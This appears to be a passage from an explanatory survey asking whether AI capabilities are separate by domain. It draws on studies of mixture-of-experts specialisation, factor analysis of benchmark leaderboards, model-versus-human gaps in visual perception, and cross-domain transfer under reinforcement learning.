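Some language models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a component called the router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The router learns during training which experts to use. Despite the name, nobody assigns an expert to a subject such as medicine or law.

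In standard models, this division of labour often has little to do with topics. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, grouped tokens by which experts processed them. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so the words of a single document were spread across many groups.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied what makes the router choose each expert. They used a second network to break the model's activity into features that each represent something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical construction. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its use, and they sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert in a single domain would have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. In both models they tested, an expert's features fell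 into about 11 clusters on average. A typical expert therefore handles many unrelated topics, though its topics are somewhat more alike than chance would produce.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts perform narrow operations. Experts in early layers tend to handle the forms of words, those in middle layers grammar, those in deeper layers knowledge of particular fields, and those in the last layers formatting. A few look like domain experts, including one that specialises in legal and patent citations. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), we should not expect a router's categories to match human ones unless training explicitly encourages it.

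However, each expert contains many neurons, which may be more specialised than the expert as a whole. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output on mathematical, medical, chat and Chinese text, and on code. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most for each type of text. Two samples of the same type shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different types. Random sets of the same size would share about 6%.

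The neurons for each domain were spread unevenly over experts that each handled several domains. The router tended to send text to the experts that held more than their share of neurons for that text's domain. This explains how some researchers could find experts used more for certain domains while others found no clear domain experts.

The results give some support to the idea that different subjects use separate neurons, since the domains included mathematics and medicine. But the averages also include Chinese and code, which Armstrong and colleagues had already found to be distinct. Format also mattered, since the sets of neurons for multiple-choice questions and for free writing shared only about 35% of their members, even when the content was of the same type. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks in Han and colleagues' study use the same template, so part of the overlap between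 the tasks may come from their format.

Wang and colleagues went further and changed how a mixture-of-experts model learns. They trained two models with the same design on the same trillion tokens of text. In one, the router could choose any experts for each token. In the other, called EMO, the router chose a pool of experts for each document, and all the document's tokens had to use experts from that pool. EMO was trained without labels for the documents' subjects.

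The tokens in EMO fell into groups such as health, US politics, and reviews of films and books. Wang and colleagues tested whether these groups could work independently by keeping only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject and giving each model exam questions in that subject. EMO lost about one percentage point of accuracy, while the standard model lost more than ten. With all its experts, EMO scored slightly higher than the standard model on one of five sets of tests and up to two points lower on the others.

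EMO shows that a model can use largely different parts for different subjects with little loss in performance. A model that spreads each subject across many parts may therefore do so because of how it was trained, not because the subjects are hard to separate. The separation in EMO is incomplete, since every subject still uses the layers that combine information from different words and one expert that processes every token. In Yudkowsky's terms, these shared parts may hold much of the background knowledge W.

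### Interference during learning

Researchers knew before they studied large language models that neural networks can develop specialised parts that nobody designed. Yang and colleagues (2019) reported that small networks trained on many tasks developed groups of neurons that were each active in only one task. Csordás and colleagues (2020) looked for modules by learning which connections a network needed for each function. Dobs and colleagues (2022) found that a network trained to recognise both faces and objects developed a largely separate part for each.

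Han and colleagues suggest that such parts form because they prevent interference. A reader of a detective novel may have to follow the grammar, guess at motives and work out the path of a bullet at the same time. If the same neurons represented all of this, the signals could get mixed up. Sharing neurons can also disrupt learning, because a change that improves one skill may damage another.

A little calculus shows when this happens. Let L_A and L_B be a model's errors on tasks A and B. In a small training step on task A, the model changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of L_A, in the direction that reduces the error. The effect on task B is approximately

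change in L_B = −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

where η is the size of the step, ∇L_A and ∇L_B are the lists of slopes for all the parameters, and the dot means that we multiply the slopes for each parameter and add up the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, with slopes of (1, 0) for task A and (−0.5, 2) for task B, and η is 0.1. The step reduces the error on A by about 0.1 but increases the error on B by about 0.05. If B did not depend on the first parameter, the step would leave B unchanged. If both tasks had positive slopes for it, the step would help both. Training should therefore favour separate neurons for tasks that conflict, and shared neurons for tasks that help each other.

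This could explain why addition and multiplication share neurons while arithmetic and grammar mostly don't. One proposed reason for specialisation in the brain is the need to save energy. Han and colleagues also point out that this cannot explain specialisation in language models, because training does not penalise them for having many active neurons. But they did not test whether interference is the cause.

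Lasy and colleagues also reason from interference, but they argue that unrelated topics can safely share an expert because they seldom occur together. An expert could do one thing with text about chemistry and another with text about tax law. The two arguments are compatible if interference depends on how often a model needs two skills at once. Most text requires both grammar and some kind of reasoning, so these should use different neurons, but chemistry and tax law could share them. If this is right, interference might explain both the specialisation that Han and colleagues found and the lack of dedicated subject neurons in the other study.

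Experiments on small networks suggest that learning several distinct tasks does not always lead a network to form separate modules. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained on tasks with clearly separate parts did not develop modules by default, but did when the researchers added random noise that grew with each neuron's activity. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), modules formed when training encouraged networks to use fewer connections or active units. These results count against Han and colleagues' suggestion that the need to avoid interference may be enough by itself to produce modules, although large language models may behave differently.

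Li and Li (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Pre-carved Niches*. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters and applied attribution patching at every step. They focused on two similar grammar tasks, which involve choosing between words like "boy" and "boys", or "man" and "men". Before training, when the model's parameters were random, the tasks already shared 15% of their top neurons, compared with the 1% expected by chance. After about 80 steps, they shared more than half. Overlap among physical reasoning tasks did not grow lastingly, and the model had barely begun to learn those tasks.

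Li and Li conclude that interference cannot be the origin of modules, because the overlap existed before the model had learned anything. This conclusion seems too strong. Their result helps explain why two very similar tasks share neurons, but it does little to explain why different domains come to use different ones. It also comes from two runs of one small model, and mainly from one grammatical construction. Still, attribution patching found shared neurons in a network that had no skills, so overlap alone is weak evidence of a module.

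### Separation in the training text

Armstrong and colleagues attribute specialisation to a model's training text. Chinese and English have few tokens in common, so training on Chinese mostly changes parameters that English doesn't use, and over billions of tokens these parameters come to form neurons dedicated to Chinese. Biology and physics texts in English share most of their words and grammar, so they change many of the same parameters. On this view, dedicated neurons form only for domains whose training texts use largely different tokens.

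This fits the difference they found between languages and subjects, but they did not vary the training text to test it. They also suggest that Chinese neurons matter for mathematics only in models trained on Chinese mathematics. They had no measurements of the training text, so they assumed which models these were.

Two results count against the strict version of this account. Han and colleagues found different neurons for physical and social reasoning, although both sets of tasks were in ordinary English. The tasks differed in vocabulary, but GPT-2 did not show the same division when given the same prompts. EMO is stronger evidence because it learned to separate health from politics, while another model trained on the same text did not. The text may therefore make some divisions easier to learn, but the training method also affects which ones a model learns.

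## Do AI abilities in different domains rise and fall together?

Two domains may be separate in the sense that a model's skill at one is a poor predictor of its skill at the other. Researchers can check this with leaderboards, which list the scores of many AI models on many benchmarks. They mostly use factor analysis, the method psychologists use to find Spearman's general factor in human test scores.

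### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher puts every column on the same scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A model with a 1 in the chemistry column scored one standard deviation above the average in chemistry. This removes differences in difficulty between benchmarks, so the rest of the analysis concerns only how the models differ from each other.

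The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. If the columns are unrelated, no such sum varies more than a single column does. If models that are high in one column tend to be high in the others, the scores reinforce each other and the sum varies much more. When p benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the first component's share of the total variance is

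share = (1 + (p − 1) r) / p

With 12 benchmarks, the share is 8% if r is 0, 54% if r is 0.5, and 100% if r is 1.

Each further component is the sum that varies most while staying uncorrelated with the earlier components. Some columns will correlate by chance, so researchers often use parallel analysis, in which they repeat the calculation on tables of random numbers and keep only the components larger than 95% of their random counterparts. Factor analysis in the strict sense splits each score into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, and its factors describe only the shared part.

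### One large factor

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard from 6 July 2026 run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Four benchmarks tested economically valuable work, such as professional tasks and banking procedures. The other eight tested scientific knowledge, physics, coding, reading long documents and following instructions.

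Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models, averaged 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, compared with about 43% for the single factor in the Scottish data.

Parallel analysis kept only this one component. Its size was 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79 from random data, while the second component's size was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The second component was also below 1, the value the threshold would approach with many more models.

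The four economic benchmarks therefore did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. A group containing them did appear when Zhu removed the effect of release dates and extracted three factors anyway. But that group also included a test of general knowledge, which was more strongly associated with it than two of the economic benchmarks were, so the group is weak evidence of a separate ability for paid work.

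Other data give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared each pair with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. (Epoch swaps the two numbers when it explains its method, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

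The number of factors depends partly on the data and the rule for counting them. Zhu mentions earlier studies that found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Zhu left out the only one that used images, because few models had a score on it, so the 79.4% describes how closely abilities on different text tasks rise and fall together.

### What release dates can produce

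Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, and this alone can make unrelated skills correlate. Suppose four labs each release one model in 2023 and another in 2026, and testers score each model out of ten on coding and chemistry. The 2023 models score 1 or 3 on each subject, and each of the four models has a different combination of scores. The 2026 models score 7 or 9 on each subject, again with a different combination for each model.

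Among the 2023 models, coding and chemistry are unrelated, since a model with a 3 in coding is equally likely to have a 1 or a 3 in chemistry. The same is true of the 2026 models, so the correlation at a fixed date is 0. Across all eight models, however, release date moves each score by 3 points above or below the overall average of 5, which contributes a variance of 9. The remaining variation of 1 point either way contributes a variance of 1. The two subjects share only the part that comes from the date, so

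correlation = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

In a table of 12 such skills, the first component would explain 91% of the variance, more than in Zhu's data. Yet once we knew a model's release date, its strength at one skill would not help us predict its strength at another.

Epoch AI warns about this problem in its own correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for rankings to differ between benchmarks.

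To find out how much of the general factor depends on release dates, Zhu fitted a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark's scores, removed it, and repeated the analysis. Release date explained about half of the variation in the models' scores on the first factor. Removing the trends reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set before the analysis.

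This near miss means little. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice the threshold. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per setting, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu also reports choosing the threshold based on a misreading of an earlier study by Kearns. Parallel analysis still found one factor after the adjustment, which is more informative and suggests that the steady improvement of models over time isn't the whole explanation.

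Adjusting for release date can understate or overstate how closely abilities are linked. If models have a general ability that improves each year, removing the trend also removes some of the variation due to that ability. But a lab may release a small model and a large one on the same day, and the large one will usually be better at most things, so unrelated skills could correlate even among models with the same release date.

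Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead. The study used 4,395 models with known parameter counts and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, but individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. After Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's size, the average fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

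Size therefore explains some of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained. The remaining 0.48 may still not reflect a shared ability, because models of equal size can differ in the amount and quality of their training data. Size was also a weak predictor of scores on some tasks, explaining between 12% and 52% of the variation.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is illusory. A standard factor analysis of these scores gave a dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. Kearns's preferred analysis, which adjusts for size, gave two large factors instead, with 41% and 36%. But this analysis also stretches out differences between scores near the top and bottom of the scale. A version with the stretching but without the size adjustment gave nearly the same two factors, with 41% and 37%, so the stretching seems to have split the general factor, not the size adjustment.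 In Zhu's data, similar stretching raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. Because these shares depend so much on the method, the fall in the average correlation is better evidence of the effect of size.

A third approach is to compare only models from the same period. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this with four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
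|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that models began to specialise when labs introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The last row is weak evidence for this because it contains only four models. With so few, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are, and one unusual model can change the result. Several models were also close to the maximum score on the older benchmarks by then, so the remaining differences between them were mostly small and accidental. The first row is more surprising because it shows a very strong general factor among models released within about a year of each other, though they too differed in size.

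### Evidence of a second dimension

Even when a single factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, additional factors can improve predictions. Zhu tested this by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. The average of the 11 scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81%. The gain was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero. The three factors also predicted most of the non-economic benchmarks better than the average did.

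This result held for the two linear prediction methods Zhu tried but reversed for two methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall. The 11 predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks, so the test can't show whether economic tasks require anything that academic ones don't. It does suggest that the leaderboard as a whole contains more than one dimension. This is consistent with the parallel analysis, because a pattern can be too weak to count as a factor and still improve predictions slightly.

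Epoch's main measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index, deliberately uses only one dimension. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who wanted to compare models that had not taken the same tests. They assume that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b measures how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, a model with a capability of 1 should score 50%, one with a capability of 2 should score 73%, and one with a capability of 3 should score 88%. A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores, which in this study came to 1,324 from 179 models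 on 38 benchmarks.

According to the formula, a more capable model must do better on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the formula is a good approximation, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its errors had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a test of repairing software and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

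Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explained about half of the variance, and its large weights were all positive. The second component was on the borderline of what chance could produce. Its weights were positive for tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative for understanding video, visual physics problems and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the nickname "Claudiness".

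Most models had scores for only some of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This may have made the scores look more uniform than they were. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are also more than a year old, and Claude's weaknesses may have changed since.

Claudiness is still useful for thinking about why a general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on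 coding and computer use had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Training a model in one domain and testing it in another would give better evidence.

### Where models fall short of people

Comparisons with people show much larger differences between domains. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar ones, and a model got full credit for a group only if it answered all four correctly on each of four attempts, so the scores measure reliability. Results for five of the models were as follows.

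| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 98% | 83% | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83% | 83% | 74% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | 82% | 33% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47% | 17% | 6% | 4% |

Errors of visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included images. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects.

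Extra reasoning also helped much less with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. Vision was the stronger of the two at low effort and the weaker at high effort, so a model's weaker domain can depend on its reasoning effort.

Kelly and colleagues included a question only if at least one of several leading models had answered it incorrectly, so their results do not show how often models fail at ordinary visual tasks. The gap between vision and both reasoning and language is also closing in the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra is about as reliable in vision as in the other two.

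People had the opposite profile. They were right 84% of the time in vision and 76% in mathematics and algorithms, while the models were right 83% and 98% of the time. People's scores come from a larger set of candidate questions, so only the order of the domains can be compared. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people.

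Perception was a weakness on two other recent benchmarks. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive reasoning about pictures, 53% of 8,573 failures came from misperceiving something visible and only 5% from faulty abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something the picture did not directly show. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranked first or joint first in 14 of them, but a weaker model, Qwen 3.8 Max, was better at perceiving colour. Vision may therefore be too broad to treat as one domain.

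Haznitrama and colleagues presented similar puzzles as text and as images, which helps separate perception from reasoning. In one test, a model had to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes unnecessarily. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only an image of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also had a text description that added no new information. The model could therefore plan the search but had trouble extracting what it needed from the picture. On puzzles that involve completing a pattern, people scored 81% with images and about 44% with letters and symbols. This difference is large, although only nine people took each text version and the figure for images comes from another study.

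The research organisation METR compares models with people using task length, measured by how long a human expert needs. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other domains, but from different starting levels, and expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Even the software figures are now uncertain for the strongest models, because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

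Performance is uneven within software too. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

### Why a general factor is compatible with large gaps

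A general factor describes how models compare with each other, while a gap such as the one in vision describes how models compare with people. Suppose that three models and a typical adult have these scores:

| | Mathematics | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 75 | 35 |
| Model C | 90 | 50 |
| Typical adult | 40 | 95 |

Across the three models, the correlation between mathematics and counting is 1, and one factor explains all of the variation. Yet every model is better than the adult at mathematics and much worse at counting. If all three models scored 10 points lower at counting, they would fall further behind the adult, but the correlation would still be 1, because factor analysis begins by subtracting each benchmark's average.

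If we rank Kelly and colleagues' 18 models by reliability in mathematics and algorithms, and again by reliability in vision, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.90. The models that are best at one are usually best at the other, even though most are considerably less reliable in vision. The models range from small, cheap ones to the largest available, so differences in size and release date probably account for much of this correlation.

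The adult in the example also shows why a single index cannot place people and models on the same scale. The adult's mathematics score would put them below Model A, but their counting score would put them above Model C. So even if an index ranks models well, we may not be able to use it to work out which human jobs they can do.

Krakauer explains that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) must match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. By that standard, a single weak domain could disqualify a model, however strongly abilities correlate across models. In psychology, by contrast, "general intelligence" refers to the correlations themselves, so a group of test-takers could have a strong general factor even if they all did badly on every test.

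Gaps can also persist while abilities improve together. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the time horizon for software tasks doubles about every seven months. Suppose horizons in another domain double at the same rate but are always a hundredth as long. Ranking models by either horizon would give the same order, but the weaker domain would be almost four years behind.

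## Does training a model in one domain improve it in others?

Training a model in one domain and measuring its performance in another before and after is a more direct test than correlating benchmark scores. The researcher controls what the model learns, so differences between models in release date or size cannot produce the result. The gain should be compared with the gain from training directly in the second domain. If training on logic raises a mathematics score by 10 points, that is impressive if training on mathematics raises it by 12, but not if it raises it by 60. The most informative experiments therefore train several copies of one model, each in a different domain, and test every copy in every domain.

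Most recent experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning, with a program that checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones.

### Four domains compared

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that has had only pretraining. They trained a separate copy for each of four domains, mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, using 5,000 problems per domain. The mathematics test was MATH500, a set of 500 problems, and the science test was GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. In the logic problems, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the model has to work out who is which. The puzzles were of 36 other types. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained.

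| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |
| Score at the start | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |

Training on logic raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics raised the logic score only about an eighth as much as training on logic did. Hardly any training except on puzzles improved the puzzle score.

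Differences of a few points mean little here, because the copies all began as the same model and their first mathematics scores still ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%. The copy trained on logic started lowest, which makes its gain look larger. It finished at 60.6%, compared with 66.3% for the copy trained on mathematics.

In studies of people, far transfer mostly disappears when the control group also does something new. The copies trained on other subjects can serve as such a control group. After training, they all scored 58% to 63% in mathematics, so training on mathematics added only another 4 to 8 points. In logic, the other copies scored 26% to 33%, while the copy trained on logic scored 98%. By this measure, training on any of the subjects produced most of the gain in mathematics, but most of the gain in logic required training on logic.

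The earlier formula for interference cannot explain this asymmetry by itself. It multiplies the slopes for two tasks, so one small step on task A changes the error on B as much as an equal step on B changes the error on A. The asymmetry must come from how the slopes change over many steps, or from how errors translate into test scores.

### Learning science or learning to answer?

The science scores began at about 10%, although random guessing among four options should give 25%. The model must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read, so training could raise its score a lot without teaching it any science. For example, a model that guesses at random scores 10% if 40% of its answers are readable, and 20% if 80% are. The copies trained on mathematics and logic finished at 19.6% and 21.5%, still below chance, so their gains are no evidence that they got better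 at science.

The science copy finished at 36.9%, which guessing cannot explain, but the base model may already have had that knowledge. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the same base model with different prompts and settings. Without further training, it scored 43.4% on a subset of GPQA and 71.6% on MATH500, better than any of the four copies in the table.

Yin and colleagues also trained this model on mathematics. Its score on MATH500 rose by 8.2 points, about a third of the gain in the table, and its science score did not change. They checked its errors on MATH500 and found faulty reasoning in 26.6% of answers before training and 19.6% after. Only 1.8% of answers before training had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Some of the improvement in mathematics is therefore real, but the gains in the table probably overstate it.

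### Why the order of training matters

Yang and colleagues also trained copies in one domain and then in another. Mathematics followed by science produced scores of 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, slightly better than training in either alone (82.8% and 38.3%). Science followed by mathematics produced only 77.8% and 25.4%. (The mathematics-only copy scored 82.8% in these tests but 66.3% in the earlier ones, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.)

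The copy trained on mathematics last may have forgotten some science, or it may have gone back to writing answers in a form that suits mathematics. Training on logic or puzzles after science did much less harm, leaving the science score at 37.5% in both cases.

The effects were larger with three domains. These are the results for the best and worst of the six possible training orders, and for a copy of the model trained on all three domains at once.

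| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone (three copies) | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

The logic score of 63.8% is surprising because that copy trained on logic last, so no later training could have made it forget. Unless this was an unlucky run, the earlier training made logic harder to learn. But the copy trained on the same three domains together did better at logic than the copy trained only on logic. The domains are therefore compatible, and a low score after one sequence of training is weak evidence that two domains are far apart.

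### Logic, code and professional knowledge

Other experiments support the asymmetry between mathematics and logic. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used an older 7-billion-parameter model and the same kind of knights-and-knaves problem. Training on mathematics raised the logic score by 8.9 points, and training on the logic problems raised it by 76.4, almost exactly what Yang and colleagues found. Logic training raised the MATH500 score by 12.0 points, compared with 19.6 for mathematics training.

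*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning across six domains in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains. Logic, questions about tables, and simulation (such as predicting a program's output) each improved mainly after training in that same domain. Training in other domains helped much more with MATH500 than with harder mathematics problems from the AIME competition.

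They trained every copy until its scores stopped rising, to try to rule out the effect of answer format. By the end, all the copies had probably learned the format. But any formatting failures would still have lowered the scores at the start, so part of the gains may come from learning the format.

The evidence on code is less consistent. Li, Pan and colleagues conclude that mathematics training hurts coding, because the average score on two sets of short programming problems fell from 67% to 61%. However, the score on the first set rose from 70% to 82% while the score on the second fell from 65% to 39%, which a general loss of coding skill would not explain. The prompts for the second set included three worked examples and those for the first had none, so the training may have changed how the model responds to examples. A narrower kind of mathematics training, in which the model combines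 given numbers to reach a target, cut the score on the first set to 24%. The losses were much smaller in a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, mathematics training raised both coding scores by 17 points or more.

Law, finance and medicine benefit least from training in other domains. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 existing models before and after reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on questions that require specialist knowledge. These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge questions. The first two got worse at knowledge questions. The third improved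 at mathematics but got worse at knowledge questions other than the kind it was trained on.

Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning about law or medicine includes the kind of reasoning that mathematics needs, but not the reverse. That does not explain why the third copy did worse in its own domain. A simpler explanation is that mathematics scores rise after almost any training, as they did for Yang and colleagues. Some of the knowledge scores have the same problem as the science scores above. After training on finance, one model's score on yes/no/maybe medical questions fell from 3.3% to 1.3%, when guessing should give about 33%.

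### Does reinforcement learning teach or elicit?

Yang et al. and Cheng, Hao et al. propose the same explanation for these patterns. Base models were trained on text containing a lot of mathematics, so further training in almost any domain can elicit mathematical ability they already have. Logic puzzles are rarer in that text, so a model has to train on them directly. If this is right, a large transfer effect shows little about how much two domains have in common, because the model would have learned the second domain before the experiment began.

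The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning elicits abilities comes from giving models many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning solve more problems than their base models when each gets a few attempts per problem, but fewer when each gets many. For example, if a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training changes these chances to 90% and 0%, the average score on one attempt rises from 10% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one. Training has made the model more reliable on average without widening the range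 of problems it can solve.

The usual training method also has trouble teaching anything completely new. It compares the answers in a group and rewards those that score above the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, those two become more likely. If all eight are wrong, every answer is equal to the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 21% of the time, as in the logic test, will get at least one of eight answers right about 85% of the time. With a success rate of 2%, as in the puzzle test, this falls to about 15%. (Real problems vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide.)

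In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this limit with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit. Applying them in that order turns 41235 into 12354 and then 42354. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none could combine them in 64 attempts at each of 150 problems. After reinforcement learning on combined problems, two of the three still scored zero. The third reached 48% on average, because it had occasionally solved a training problem by luck before the reinforcement learning began.

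Qu then gave the models 100 worked examples of combined problems. One of the models that had been stuck at zero then succeeded on 6% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. The share of problems it could solve within 64 attempts rose from 18% to 48%. Reinforcement learning can therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve, as well as make it more reliable, but it needs some initial success. Training in another domain might provide that initial success.

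Later studies also found exceptions to the pattern at large k. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training let their models solve more zebra puzzles (logic problems in which clues determine who owns what), even when the models were allowed many attempts per puzzle. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) usually found the original pattern in mathematics. But on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

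### Does transfer depend on pretraining?

Some results fit the pretraining explanation well. In *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), training a small model on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Algebra and geometry are standard school subjects that probably appear in its pretraining data. But training on algebra or games slightly lowered its score on unfamiliar puzzles about patterns in grids. The speed of some gains also suggests elicitation. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on about 1,000 requests from ordinary conversations, its score on MATH500 rose by 4.8 points, and using five times as many requests added only 2.8 more.

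However, neither group that proposed the explanation measured how much of each domain was in the pretraining text. They inferred that logic was rare partly from the same weak transfer they wanted to explain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of domain overlap and the training process.

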